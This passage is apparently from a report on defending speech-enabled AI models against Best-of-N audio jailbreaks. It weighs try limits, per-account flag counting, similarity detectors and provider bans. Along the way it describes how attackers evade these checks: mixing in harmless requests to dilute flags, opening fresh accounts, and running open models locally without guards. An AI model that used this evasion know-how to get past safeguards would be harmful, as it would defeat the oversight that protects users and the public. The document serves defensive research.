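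Research on images gives a further reason to doubt whether extra reasoning would help with audio. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) studied images that an attacker had altered to mislead a model. One open model gained little from extra reasoning until the researchers trained its image encoder to withstand such alterations. They propose that reasoning helps only when the model can already represent the altered input well enough to follow its instructions.

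A speech model also reasons about whatever its encoder passes on, so the same may be true of edited recordings. But the altered images came from optimisation, whereas random audio edits usually leave the request easy to recognise. These experiments all used text or images, so none of them tested whether longer reasoning protects a speech model. Longer reasoning would also add delay in conversation.

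### Limits on the account

The text results give some idea of how much a limit on tries would help. Hughes and colleagues succeeded on 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 tries, but on only 41% with 100. The first 100 tries produced between 53% and 71% of the successes on the Claude and GPT models, but only 22% to 30% on the Gemini models, so a limit of 100 would have prevented most of the successes on Gemini.

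Such a limit would still be too high to stop edits combined with a spoken jailbreak prefix, which needed only 31 tries to match the original attack on Gemini 1.5 Pro. A limit that resets daily would only slow an attacker down. At 100 tries a day, a run of 7,200 would take 72 days.

A filter too weak to stop single tries can still identify an attacker who keeps trying, if the service counts how many of each account's requests the filter flags. Counting all requests wouldn't work, because ordinary users also make many. Suppose the filter flags half of an attacker's recordings and 1% of an ordinary user's requests, and the service suspends any account with ten flags in its last 100 requests. The attacker reaches the limit after about 20 tries, while the ordinary user has less than a one in ten million chance of reaching it in any given 100 requests.

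That calculation assumes that flags are independent, which is unfair to people whose work involves dangerous subjects and may trigger the filter repeatedly. It also assumes that the attacker sends only harmful requests. An attacker who sent nine harmless requests with each harmful one would get only about five flags per 100 requests.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) examines this kind of dilution in text. A defence that inspected only a user's latest prompts failed once the attacker added enough harmless ones. Keeping up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, however old, improved detection. This method requires the service to link each person's requests.

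Another approach is to look for near-identical requests. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) proposes counting the characters that differ between prompts in a session, since a long run of small differences suggests someone is probing the system. It also proposes watching for accounts that repeatedly come close to their usage limit without crossing it. For a voice service, transcripts would be the natural text to compare.

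A detector that relies only on similarity between queries can mistake harmless use for an attack. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that a series of stills from a security camera could look like an attack on an image classifier. The voice equivalent might be a person repeating a question that the assistant keeps mishearing. The researchers also evaded Blacklight, an existing detector that compares fingerprints of incoming queries. These proposals for detecting repeated requests concern text and images, so their results can't show how many edited recordings a voice service would let through before detecting the attack.

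Companies already act against accounts that send risky requests. According to OpenAI's developer guidance, an organisation whose GPT-5 requests repeatedly reach a high risk level gets an error and a warning. It loses access if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. A full Best-of-N run uses about ten hours of audio and could finish well before then. OpenAI can also block a single user if the developer sends a code identifying that user with each request. These codes are optional, and the Realtime API for voice supports them. The guidance currently describes such blocks for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry.

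OpenAI also says it may revoke access for attempts to get around its safeguards. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 of those bans on appeal. The total covers every kind of violation, so it doesn't measure how many people were running jailbreaks or how far they got.

A banned attacker can open another account, which is why OpenAI tells developers to stop blocked users from signing up again. If each account is limited to 100 tries, 72 accounts are enough for a run of 7,200. For an open model, the attacker needs no account. They can run a copy on their own computer, leave out the guard and the defensive prompt, and make as many tries as they like.
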